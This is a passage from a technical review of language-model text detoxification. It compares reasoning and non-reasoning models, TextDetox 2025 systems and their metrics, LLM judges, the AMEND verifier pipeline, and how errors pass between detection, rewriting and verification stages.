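A second classifier measured tone by labelling each rewrite as toxic, neutral or polite. The desired label is neutral, meaning that the rewrite keeps the feeling but removes the abuse. When annotators compared neutral and polite rewrites of 100 texts, they preferred the neutral one 79 times. The table pairs each reasoning model with a model from the same company that Wang and colleagues do not list as a reasoning model. All figures are percentages of the rewrites.

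| Model | Sentence rated non-toxic | Toxic tone | Neutral tone | Polite tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 18.3 | 67.2 | 14.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 72.9 | 38.5 | 56.8 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 86.4 | 20.9 | 57.8 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 80.9 | 30.6 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, second listing | 78.3 | 32.3 | 56.2 | 11.4 |
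| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 81.4 | 27.7 | 57.8 | 14.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro understand the task more deeply, because so few of their rewrites are too polite. They add that the emotional intensity of these rewrites makes a classifier more likely to rate them as toxic. The results don't support this as a claim about reasoning in general, because in three of the four pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning model's rewrites were more polite. R1's rewrites were about as toxic as V3's, but more of them were polite and fewer were neutral, which most annotators would have liked less. Only the OpenAI pair fits the paper's account, and in that pair the reasoning model left a toxic tone in more than twice as many rewrites.

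In the two best-known pairs, o1 stayed closer to the original content than GPT-4o did (95.1 against 93.8 out of 100), while R1 moved further from it than V3 did (92.5 against 94.1). R1's result resembles o3-mini's in TextDetox, and o1's is the opposite. Training a model to reason doesn't seem to determine how heavily it edits. The rest of its training, which differs between companies, may matter more.

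The classifiers may also have penalized light edits. Wang and colleagues trained the tone classifier entirely on ToxiRewriteCN and, judging by the number of training examples, used all 1,556 toxic originals. A classifier trained to label a sentence toxic might well give the same label to a rewrite that changes only one word. Of the models in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o1 stayed closest to the original content, and they also had the most rewrites labelled toxic. They may have left more abuse in the text, but the classifier could have exaggerated the difference.

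### Disguised insults and long dialogues

As in detection, reasoning ought to help most with insults that a model has to decode or trace through a conversation. The emoji and sound-alike sentences make up 88 texts in total. The classifier rated these numbers of rewrites as non-toxic:

| Company | Reasoning model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 64 of 88 | 38 of 88 |
| Alibaba | 49 of 88 | 36 of 88 |
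| DeepSeek | 67 of 88 | 68 of 88 |
| OpenAI | 36 of 88 | 69 of 88 |

Reasoning could therefore help a lot, make no difference, or make the rewrites worse, depending on the company. The results for multi-turn dialogues are a little more encouraging. R1 did best of any model, with 26 of 34 dialogues rated non-toxic, compared with 22 for V3 and 18 for GPT-4o. R1 also gave 19 dialogues a neutral tone, compared with 13 for V3. But the difference of four non-toxic dialogues between R1 and V3 could easily be chance, and o1 did no better than GPT-4o.

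The two Qwen3 runs come closest to a test that switches thinking on and off in the same model. Wang and colleagues list Qwen3-235B once among the reasoning models, with its reasoning mode enabled, and again among the open-source models, so their 17 models are really 16. The paper never says that thinking was off in the second run, and the two runs may have differed in other ways. If thinking was the only difference, it raised the share of disguised insults whose rewrites were rated non-toxic by three points, mostly by producing more polite rewrites rather than more neutral ones. On ordinary sentences the gain was two points, from 89.3% to 91.2%. A larger gain on disguised insults is what one would hope to see from reasoning.

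None of these comparisons isolates the effect of thinking on rewriting. Using an empty thinking block, as Chegini and colleagues did with detectors, would do that. People would also need to judge the rewrites' meaning and tone, because automatic similarity scores penalise free rewrites whether or not they are good. All the reasoning models in these tests date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so o3-mini's losses in languages such as Tatar are a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would do.

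### Asking an ordinary model to work in steps

A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it. If it first writes that "liar" is the offensive word and that the author wants the name of a store, those notes can influence the rewrite. Chain-of-thought prompting can work this way only if the model writes the notes down. A prompt that lists several steps but asks only for the finished sentence may give the model better instructions, but it doesn't make the model reason in writing.

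Several TextDetox 2025 teams used prompts with steps. The team ducanhhbtt, whose system *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes, combined them with fine-tuning. Hosseinbeigi, Kelishami and colleagues (2025), in *MetaDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, added examples and a choice among many candidates. Farid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, relied on a six-step prompt with a few examples, under the team name humairafaridq. A fourth team, SomethingAwful, had Llama 3.1 reason explicitly before it rewrote. Their J scores, with GPT-4 and its basic prompt for comparison, were:

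| Team | Model | Nine languages, automatic | Nine languages, judge | Six new languages, automatic | Six new languages, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ducanhhbtt | Gemma 3 12B | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox | DeepSeek | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |
| humairafaridq | GPT-4o-mini | 0.636 | 0.768 | 0.578 | 0.718 |
| SomethingAwful | Llama 3.1 | 0.549 | 0.663 | 0.511 | 0.579 |
| GPT-4 baseline | GPT-4 | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |

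On the nine languages, ducanhhbtt and MetaDetox ranked first and second of the 14 teams by automatic score. SomethingAwful ranked last, one place behind d1n910, the DeepSeek-R1 system from Peng and colleagues. Systems with reasoning or written steps therefore appear at both ends of the ranking, so finding out what those steps contributed requires tests that add or remove them within a single system.

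### The Gemma 3 system

The ducanhhbtt team prompts its model to identify the toxic elements, work out the meaning of the whole sentence, rewrite it in neutral words, and check that the result is not toxic. The team wrote the prompt in English and used a reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to translate it into the other languages. With each message, the system also gives the model the three most similar toxic sentences from its training data, their rewrites, and a list of the offensive words it has found.

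The paper's abstract credits basic chain-of-thought prompting with a gain of 0.088 in J. That figure is misleading, because it is the gain over a smaller model with no examples. These are the stages of development in the order that the text gives, with scores on the development data:

| Stage | Nine languages | Six new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, no examples | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with examples | 0.584 | 0.499 |
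| Gemma 3 12B, with examples | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| The same, with chain-of-thought prompt | 0.650 | 0.592 |
| After a further training phase | 0.685 | 0.607 |
| After another training phase | 0.692 | 0.642 |

Tripling the size of the model accounts for most of the 0.088. Adding the chain-of-thought prompt contributed 0.007 in both groups of languages, less than either training phase added in the six new languages. The legend of the paper's chart puts the prompt one stage later, where the gain is 0.035 on the nine languages and 0.015 on the six. Even if the legend is right, written reasoning steps played a modest part in a system that won mainly because of its model and training. The model may not have written any steps at all, since it was trained to answer with sentence pairs in a fixed format.

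The prompt's final toxicity check didn't always work either. The team read 150 input-output pairs in each language. In Hinglish, 6.7% of the rewrites still contained abuse from messages with several toxic elements, and one message came back unchanged. In French and Italian, the system sometimes replaced a vulgar insult with the local word for "idiots". About 30% of the Amharic rewrites were ungrammatical or meaningless, which a toxicity check would not catch.

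Access to the human rewrites also raised the winning score. The system produced three candidates for each test sentence, and the team submitted the one with the highest J measured against the human rewrite. Platforms have no human rewrites of real messages, so the same system would have to choose in some other way and would probably do worse.

### MetaDetox

The prompt that Hosseinbeigi and colleagues used asks DeepSeek's general model for three things:

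1. Identify the toxic parts of the message.
2. Explain why they are toxic.
3. Rewrite the message in a mild, a neutral and a formal style.

This prompt asks for an explanation as well as the result. It also includes worked examples that the team generated with ChatGPT, with 8 to 12 for each of the nine languages that have training pairs and 12 to 16 for the others.

MetaDetox produces five candidates in each of three styles. It ranks the candidates within each style by toxicity and similarity to the original, and keeps the top one. The team then submitted all three versions to the competition's scorer and kept the best-scoring version of each sentence. MetaDetox, like ducanhhbtt's system, therefore used the test's own score to choose its final answers.

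Hosseinbeigi and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 English sentences. J was 0.742 with the ranking and 0.681 without it. The choice of examples mattered about as much, since J moved by up to 0.05 in either direction when they tried other random batches. They don't report results for a version without the written steps.

However, the result without ranking gives a rough idea of what the prompt achieved by itself. On the full English test, o3-mini scored 0.688 and GPT-4 0.708, each with one attempt and a basic prompt. These scores are only loosely comparable, because the 100 sentences may have been harder or easier than the full 600. Still, there is no sign that adding steps and examples to the prompt made a single attempt better than a strong model's attempt without them. MetaDetox seems to owe much of its success to making many attempts and choosing well among them. It did well on the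 automatic measures and also led the judge's ranking on the nine languages.

### GPT-4o-mini with a six-step prompt

Farid and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small non-reasoning model, a more cautious set of steps. Their prompt told it to examine the sentence, identify the toxic words, find a neutral synonym for each, substitute them, review the result, and return the final sentence. It was to make no other changes and to repeat a harmless sentence as it is.

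On the nine languages, GPT-4o-mini came within 0.001 of GPT-4 on the automatic score and did better on the judge's ratings. It was well ahead of o3-mini, at 0.636 against 0.562, which suggests a small model need not do badly at this task. Its average similarity was 0.82, against 0.70 for o3-mini, but its non-toxicity was 0.88 against 0.97. The ban on other changes would produce this pattern of higher similarity and lower non-toxicity, whether or not the steps made the model reason more.

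Farid and colleagues also describe a plain prompt that tells the model to substitute the toxic word, but they don't report its scores alongside those of the six-step version. Even that comparison wouldn't have separated the effect of the steps from that of the ban. A more useful test would keep the ban and the examples but drop the steps. The six-step prompt also ends by asking for the finished sentence as plain text, so the model may have skipped the written reasoning.

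### SomethingAwful and R³-Detox

SomethingAwful's system generated five rewrites with explicit reasoning and chose among them using a score based on overlapping words. Dementieva and colleagues report no version of the system without the reasoning. Across the nine languages, it averaged 0.96 for non-toxicity and 0.69 for similarity, almost the same as o3-mini. Like o3-mini, it removed toxicity thoroughly but kept less of the original text.

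According to Farid and colleagues, a team of the same name won the human evaluation in 2024. It used Llama 3 with ten examples per language, plus a fine-tuned model for Amharic, and scored 0.774. The added reasoning may not explain the fall from first place to last, because the model, the competitors and the scoring also changed.

A model can also name a harmless word as toxic in its written reasoning and then remove it. Villate Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2025), in *Reflect, Reason, Rephrase (R³-Detox)*, try to prevent this with Shapley values, which divide a score among the parts that produced it. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives 0.70 to "stupid" alone, 0.02 to "idea" alone and 0.78 to "stupid idea". Adding "stupid" raises the score by 0.70 if it is added first and by 0.76 if it is added after "idea", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.73. The value for "idea" is the average of 0.02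 and 0.08, which is 0.05. For a longer message, the calculation averages over every order in which the words could be added.

R³-Detox uses these values to help the model identify the toxic elements. In the same prompt, the model then assesses the whole message and rewrites it. The worked examples come from three existing datasets of offensive texts and paraphrases, to which the researchers added written reasoning. Villate Castillo and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier ones, including models that simply follow an instruction. But the improvement could come from the Shapley values or the examples as easily as from the written steps. The values also carry over the classifier's mistakes, so if the classifier treats a harmless word as a sign of toxicity, the values will point the model to that word.

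## Checking the rewrite

The verifier is meant to catch the rewriter's mistakes, some of which are easy to miss. Two examples come from the texts that Park used to compare local edits with free rewrites. In one, "You're a fucking waste of space" became "You're a waste of space", which drops the swear word but is still an attack. In the other, "That was a dumb comment" became "That was a thoughtful comment", which is polite and changes only one word, but turns a criticism into praise.

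A list of offensive words would miss a rewrite that is still toxic but uses none of those words, and it would also miss one that changes the original meaning. The verifier therefore needs a proper check for toxicity and a separate check for meaning. It also needs a check for fluency, because a rewrite can be harmless and faithful but ungrammatical.

### How TextDetox 2025 measures each quality

To measure toxicity, Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on about 5,000 labelled texts in each of the 15 languages. The model estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and the scorer runs it on the original, the rewrite and the human rewrite. The rewrite scores 0 if its estimated probability is higher than the original's, and 1 if it is lower than the human rewrite's. Otherwise, the score is the estimated probability that the rewrite is non-toxic.

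Suppose the classifier gives the original a toxicity of 0.90, and the human rewrite still gets 0.30, perhaps because the subject is unpleasant. A machine rewrite with a toxicity of 0.28 gets full marks, while one with 0.40 gets a mark of 0.60. The human rewrite indicates how low a toxicity score to expect for a text on this subject.

The scorer compares meaning using LaBSE, a model that turns a sentence into an embedding. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Similarity to the original has a weight of 0.4, and similarity to the human rewrite has a weight of 0.6.

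For fluency, the scorer uses a compressed version of XCOMET, a model built to evaluate machine translation. XCOMET normally compares a translation with its source text and a reference translation. Here it compares the rewrite with the original text and a human rewrite. The 2024 competition used ChrF instead, which counts the character sequences that a rewrite shares with the human one.

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, tested these measures against human ratings of 20 systems in nine languages. Raters judged whether the rewrite was fluent, whether it meant the same as the original, and which of the two was more toxic. ChrF scores had almost no relation to the human fluency ratings in five languages, including English. XCOMET scores matched the fluency ratings better, but the match was still weak in German and Hindi. The new toxicity score matched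 human toxicity ratings better than the classifier's probability alone in every language except English.

In five of the nine languages, human ratings of meaning preservation agreed better with similarity to the original alone than with similarity to the human rewrite alone or with the two combined. Protasov and colleagues suggest that the raters cared more about keeping the original message than about matching how the human rewrite paraphrased it.

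### Checking without a human rewrite

All three of these measures use a human rewrite, and a platform has none for a message that someone has just written. A live verifier therefore has to drop part of each measure:

| Check | TextDetox 2025 compares the rewrite with | A live verifier can use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | The original and the human rewrite | The classifier's score, with a fixed threshold |
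| Meaning | The original and the human rewrite | Similarity to the original, or a language model's judgment |
| Fluency | The original and the human rewrite | A language model's judgment or simple grammar checks |

A fixed toxicity threshold will sometimes reject a good rewrite. A threshold of 0.20 would reject the human rewrite in the example above. The problem seems smaller when checking meaning, because similarity to the original agreed well with human judgments on its own.

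However, that similarity falls whenever the wording changes, even if the message doesn't. To test how much this matters, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a set of 500 rewrites in which similar wording is a misleading sign of similar content. Each original has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that stays close to the wording but contains a factual error. One example makes a headline about a lunch between the presidents of China and Brazil more positive. In the faithful version, the two presidents strengthen ties over lunch. The unfaithful version keeps more of the wording but replaces Brazil's president with the Brazilian first lady.

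On this test, many common similarity measures had no correlation with human ratings of content. This doesn't contradict Protasov's result. When a real system's rewrite is far from the original, it has often lost some of the content, so similarity is a reasonable guide on average. Pauli and colleagues deliberately designed their test to remove that link. But a verifier is meant to catch the exceptions, such as "thoughtful" in place of "dumb", and similarity is least reliable for these.

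Their alternative asks whether each word of the rewrite has a legitimate reason to be there. A language model reads the original with three different instructions: rewrite it in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token in the rewrite, the method takes the highest of the three probabilities that the model assigns to it, then averages the logarithms:

C = (1/n) × Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

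In our earlier example, "wrong" would be a likely replacement for "stupid" under an instruction to make the sentence non-toxic. "First lady" in place of "president" is unlikely under all three instructions, so it lowers the score. The method needs no human rewrite and runs on models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, so a live verifier could use it. It may be weaker at detecting omissions because it scores only the words in the rewrite. For example, dropping "liar" from the message about the store might lower the score only slightly.

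Some failures fall outside the usual three checks. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025), a person labelled what was wrong with 36 faulty detoxifications. Besides leftover abuse, changed meaning and missing parts, the faults included refusals, added comments, replies to the message instead of rewrites, and output in English when the original was Russian.

A scolding reply can be fluent and non-toxic, so only the meaning check can catch it. Text in the wrong language might pass that check too, because LaBSE is designed to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. A pipeline that serves several languages should therefore check the output language separately.

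### Language models as judges

A language model can directly judge whether the original and the rewrite mean the same thing. To test whether such judgments agree with people's, Dementieva and colleagues used rewrites that people had rated for two earlier competitions, with 12,279 pairs of originals and rewrites for training and 4,320 for testing.

Six models judged the rewrites without fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were fine-tuned on the human ratings. Each judge was scored by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if it ranks the rewrites in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

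The fine-tuned Llama did better than the alternatives on both meaning and toxicity in most languages, so the organisers chose it as the competition's judge. This helps platforms that can afford to collect ratings, since an 8-billion-parameter model is fairly cheap to run. Its advantage may be smaller on new messages, though. In the similar test by Protasov and colleagues, the training and test sets contained different systems' rewrites of the same toxic sentences, so the fine-tuned model had already seen the originals.

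The models judged fluency poorly, and none reached a correlation above 0.35 with the human ratings. Fine-tuning didn't help, because 11,295 of the training rewrites were fluent and only 984 were not. Both fine-tuned models learned to label everything fluent, which is correct 92% of the time on such data.

The competition's judge scores therefore still use XCOMET for fluency. This makes them less independent of the human rewrites than they appear, because one of the three scores multiplied together depends on a reference. Using XCOMET also helps explain why unchanged copies of the input score as high as they do. A copy gets 0.5 for non-toxicity, the judge's score for two equally toxic texts, and 1 for keeping the meaning. In English, XCOMET gives the copies 0.739 for fluency, so their joint score is 0.739 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.37.

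The judge and the embeddings can disagree sharply about meaning. These are the average English scores for two systems from the competition:

| System | Similarity by embeddings | Same meaning, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 0.882 | 0.768 |
| o3-mini | 0.768 | 0.995 |

Deletion leaves most words in place, so embedding similarity stays high even when the sentence no longer conveys the original point. o3-mini changes more of the wording but, according to the judge, almost never changes the message. A verifier that relied on embeddings would therefore score the deletions above o3-mini's rewrites.

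The judge gave the human rewrites in Russian an average meaning score of 0.842, below the 0.910 it gave the fine-tuned mT0 model. The people who wrote them may have departed further from the originals, or the judge may score light edits higher. Either way, a pipeline that used this judge with a strict threshold would reject a fair number of rewrites that people had approved.

General-purpose judges can also disagree with people about which of two rewrites is better. In Park's study, GPT-4o agreed with the most common human choice on 67% of the pairs where both the model and the people had a clear preference, and GPT-4o-mini on 69%. But people and models mostly preferred free rewrites, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini.

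*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that language models and combinations of measures can come closer to human ratings than older measures do, but notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard. Until they do, a platform would be wise to test its verifier on its own messages.

### Whether a judge should reason first

In the organisers' test, the reasoning model did worse in most languages than a fine-tuned Llama a quarter of its size. But Llama had been trained on thousands of human ratings and the reasoning model had not, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless for checking. Protasov and colleagues found that the same reasoning model's toxicity judgements agreed with people's better than any other judge's in Russian, and were among the best in Arabic and Spanish. Neither test included the model with its reasoning turned off.

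Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, though not on detoxified text. They had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters choose the better of two answers, with thinking on and off. Thinking helped most on mathematics and code. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made the choice worse. In the individual cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something step by step, but hurt when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

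*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports more favourable results. Thinking models scored 84.45 on a multilingual test of general judging, and non-thinking models scored 75.57. This test didn't cover detoxification either.

In the verifier, reasoning is more promising for checking meaning than for judging rudeness, though none of these studies tested this. Comparing the meaning of two sentences is somewhat like the tasks where reasoning helped. A judge could list the claims, demands and accusations in the original and look for each one in the rewrite, which would give it a good chance of noticing that "liar" had disappeared. Judging rudeness is closer to the safety tasks, and the detector results are another reason for caution there, because reasoning made wrong verdicts look certain.

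The little evidence on explaining errors shows no clear benefit from reasoning models. Chirkova and colleagues asked several models to explain the errors in 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, including the 36 detoxifications. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, was right 56.1% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 55.4%, a difference of about two cases. GPT-4o correctly explained 77.8% of the detoxification errors. But the models were told that each output was faulty and were given a correct answer, so checking outputs in a live pipeline would be harder.

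### Thresholds and weighted sums

A verifier needs a rule for combining its three scores. A weighted sum can hide a loss of meaning, as the Russian results described earlier showed, so it can also pick the wrong rewrite. The invented scores below show how that could happen with the message "Again, give me the name of the store or fuck off, liar." The weighted sum uses Wang's weights of 0.55 for non-toxicity, 0.30 for meaning and 0.15 for fluency.

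| Candidate | Toxicity | Meaning | Fluency | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, give me the name of the store or go away, liar." | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| "Again, give me the name of the store or leave me alone. I don't believe you." | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| "Could you recommend a good store?" | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The third candidate has the highest weighted sum even though it changes the subject, because its complete lack of hostility outweighs the loss of the demand and the accusation. If the verifier required a meaning score of at least 0.72, it would discard this candidate before comparing sums and choose the second one.

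Multiplying the three scores, as J does, would also choose the second. But a product only ranks the candidates. If the question about a good store were the only candidate, a system that took the highest product would return it, whereas a system that required minimum scores could return nothing. A verifier can in this way flag a message that may be non-detoxifiable.

The choice of weights can also determine which kind of edit scores better. Park scored 30 pairs of rewrites with a weighted sum of similarity and toxicity reduction. The local edit won 86.7% of the pairs when all the weight was on similarity, but only 23.3% of the same pairs when all the weight was on toxicity reduction.

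Minimum scores are arbitrary too. A candidate that scores 0.71 for meaning fails and one that scores 0.73 passes, although no critic is likely to be that precise. The advantage of minimum scores is that a developer can say what each one means and test it against examples that people have judged.

### How AMEND chooses a rewrite

Wang's *AMEND* puts these minimum scores into a complete procedure. In its newer version, called AMEND Lite, a message goes through these steps:

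1. The toxicity critic reads the message. If it finds the message safe, the procedure stops.
2. A language model rewrites the message in the three ways described earlier. The change of tone has to keep the writer's stance, and the broader paraphrase has to protect names, facts and negations. The system removes empty and duplicate answers.
3. Three critics score each candidate separately. The toxicity critic also lists any toxic words that remain.
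4. The system discards every candidate that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency.
5. It ranks the rest by the weighted sum and selects the best.
6. If the selected rewrite still contains toxic words, the system gives the list to the minimal editor for one repair.
7. It accepts the repair only if it passes both minimum scores and is clearly less toxic, or is no more toxic and contains fewer toxic words.

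Step 4 sets no minimum for non-toxicity, so a faithful but still rude candidate can win. The second candidate in the table, with a toxicity of 0.35, is an example. Step 6 is meant to handle such cases.

If no candidate passes step 4, the system accepts none of them and records the one with the smallest total shortfall from the two minimum scores as a starting point for repair. For example, a candidate with 0.60 for meaning and 0.90 for fluency falls short by 0.12, and one with 0.70 and 0.65 falls short by 0.07, so the system would record the second.

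The three critics are less independent than they appear, because the same small model, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, writes the candidates and plays every critic, with a different prompt for each job. Hiding which role wrote a candidate prevents a critic from favouring, say, the paraphraser, but if the model misinterprets an insult when rewriting, it will probably misinterpret it when judging too. Each answer was also limited to 128 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

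### What the tests of AMEND found

Wang ran two tests, each on 100 English sentences from ParaDetox, and repeated each test three times with different random seeds. The first compared single roles with a choice among all three. Choosing among the roles raised the joint score by 0.051 over the best single role, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.022 to 0.081, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

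The same test included an older version that could run the whole procedure up to three times. The extra rounds raised the score by only another 0.006. The interval, −0.003 to 0.016, includes zero, so they may have added nothing.

They also had little left to do. In 243 of the 300 runs, the system stopped because it had reached its toxicity target. In another 24, it made no rewrite because the critic classified the original as safe. Since every sentence in the test contained a listed harmful term, some of these 24 were probably mistakes. If so, the same critic might also accept abusive rewrites.

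The second test compared AMEND Lite with the older version on 100 new sentences. AMEND Lite scored 0.660 and the older version 0.611, with an interval for the difference of 0.021 to 0.079. The share of rewrites without any listed toxic word rose from 82% to 88%, and their overlap with the human rewrites rose slightly. AMEND Lite also needed fewer calls to the model.

This suggests that one targeted repair is better than open-ended revision, but it doesn't show which part of the new design helped, because Wang changed the repair prompt and the rule for accepting a repair at the same time. Both versions also averaged barely more than one round per sentence, so the result depends on a small number of repaired sentences.

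The tests also don't compare minimum scores with a weighted sum alone, because every version that chose among the roles used the minimums. The example of the store makes a convincing case for them, but the tests don't measure how often they change or improve the choice.

Wang relies on a word list and on word overlap with the human rewrite, which further limits the results. "You're a waste of space" could count as fully detoxified under these measures.

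The word "thoughtful" in Park's other example would barely lower the score for meaning. If a human had written "That was a bad comment, think before you speak," the machine version with "thoughtful" would share eight of its nine words and score 0.89. Wang reports no human ratings, so the tests can't show whether AMEND makes fewer mistakes of this kind. They also don't cover other languages or larger models.

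### Revising more than once

Revising a text again can make it worse. In one case Wang describes, a message's toxicity score was 0.08 after the first round and 0.78 after the second, and it kept swinging up and down as the system alternated between softening the message too much and putting abusive words back.

The conflict between the goals probably explains this. When one critic rates the softened version as unfaithful, the rewriter moves back towards the abusive original, and the toxicity critic then pushes it away again. In the 300 runs of the older version, Wang's system stopped 22 times because it detected such a cycle.

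AMEND Lite's rule for accepting repairs prevents this. A version with a toxicity of 0.78 could never replace one with 0.08, whatever its other scores. A simpler system could get much of the same protection by storing every version and returning the best one instead of the last.

Repeated revision is usually more stable when it has no conflicting goals. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), models repeatedly revised scientific abstracts. They made most of their changes in the first few rounds, then adjusted only details such as punctuation and phrasing. By then, the text had settled into the model's own style. Even this would be a drawback for a detoxified message, because the author might no longer recognise their own voice.

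*GIER* (2025) followed revision over five rounds on tasks such as checking scientific claims and answering questions about privacy policies. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and later changes were negligible or made the results worse. On the privacy task, the answers included more of the relevant sentences with each round but also more irrelevant ones, so counting only the relevant sentences would have shown steady improvement.

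The stopping rule may therefore matter more than the number of rounds allowed. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that stopping once a threshold is reached works better than running a fixed number of rounds. In detoxification, the threshold would have to come from the verifier's own scores. A loop that checks only toxicity can stop at a harmless sentence about something else, and even one that also checks meaning can stop at an insult that the toxicity critic fails to detect. Each extra round is another chance to produce a good version, but also a bad one that the verifier accepts.

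## How errors pass from stage to stage, and whether staging pays

A mistake does the most damage when no later stage can correct it. If the detector misses a toxic message, the rewriter never receives it. A message with the wrong type label may still get a good rewrite, and the verifier can send back a bad one.

### One hundred toxic texts

Suppose 100 toxic texts enter a pipeline, and each can be made non-toxic without changing its meaning. The rates below are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such batches.

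1. The detector catches 90 texts and misses 10.
2. The type predictor labels 80% of the 90 correctly, so 72 have the right label and 18 the wrong one.
3. The rewriter succeeds with 85% of the correctly labelled texts (61.2) and 60% of the others (10.8). That makes 72 good rewrites and 18 bad ones.
4. The verifier accepts 90% of the good rewrites and 20% of the bad ones.

The pipeline therefore publishes 64.8 good rewrites and 3.6 bad ones, misses 10 texts and sends 21.6 back.

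Multiplying the four accuracies gives 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.55, or about 55 good rewrites, which is almost ten too few because the calculation assumes that a wrong label always ruins the rewrite. The rewriter still handles 10.8 of the 18 mislabeled texts well, and the verifier accepts 9.7 of the results.

It also ignores what happens to the 21.6 texts that the verifier sends back. If the rewriter tries them again with the same labels and the same success rates, the pipeline publishes another 15.0 good rewrites and 1.0 bad one, for totals of 79.8 and 4.6. These totals are optimistic, because 14.4 of the 21.6 texts came back after a real failure and are probably harder than average. In Wang's tests of AMEND, extra rounds added almost nothing, but choosing among different kinds of rewrite helped.

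To find the stage most worth improving, we can halve the error rates of each stage in turn, without a second attempt:

| Change | Good rewrites published | Bad rewrites published | Texts missed | Texts sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| Detector misses 5% instead of 10% | 68.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 22.8 |
| Type predictor is wrong for 10% instead of 20% | 66.8 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
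| Rewriter fails half as often with either kind of label | 72.9 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Verifier rejects 5% of good rewrites and accepts 10% of bad ones | 68.4 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Improving the rewriter helps most here, adding 8.1 good rewrites and halving the number of bad ones published. Halving the type predictor's errors helps least, adding 2.0 good rewrites, because most wrong labels don't ruin the rewrite. If they always did, the gain would be 6.9. The studies of type labels discussed earlier did not measure how much a wrong label hurts, so a developer would have to measure this before working on the type predictor.

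Allowing a second attempt at each rewrite narrows the gap between the gain from a better rewriter and the gain from a better detector. With one retry at the same success rates, the better rewriter adds 5.4 good rewrites and the better detector adds 4.4. A retry partly makes up for a weak rewriter, but it can't help with a text that the detector missed. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more of those texts, but this example leaves out the false alarms that would follow.

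### When one model writes and checks

The example assumes that the verifier rejects 80% of bad rewrites no matter which model wrote them. That is doubtful if the same model both rewrites and verifies, as in AMEND. A model that removes "liar" from the message about the store because it classes the word as plain abuse will probably find nothing missing when it checks the rewrite. The two errors are correlated, so the verifier is more likely to fail on the texts that the rewriter got wrong.

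If this raised the share of bad rewrites that the verifier accepts from 20% to 60%, the pipeline would publish 10.8 bad rewrites instead of 3.6. The number of good rewrites would stay the same, so a platform that counted only good rewrites would not notice the increase in bad ones.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a verifier's benefit by its "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example, 64.8 of the 68.4 accepted rewrites are good (94.7%), compared with 80% of all rewrites, so the gain is 14.7 percentage points. With correlated errors, the gain falls to 5.7 points. A verifier that accepted bad rewrites at the same rate as good ones would have a gain of zero.

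Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another family of models. Models that solved more problems themselves were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

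Training models to reason made them less useful for checking their own answers and more useful for checking answers from other model families. Self-checking may help less because reasoning models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These results suggest using a reasoning model to check rewrites from a different company's model. But the gains were largest in mathematics and logic, and a rewrite has no single correct answer to check against.

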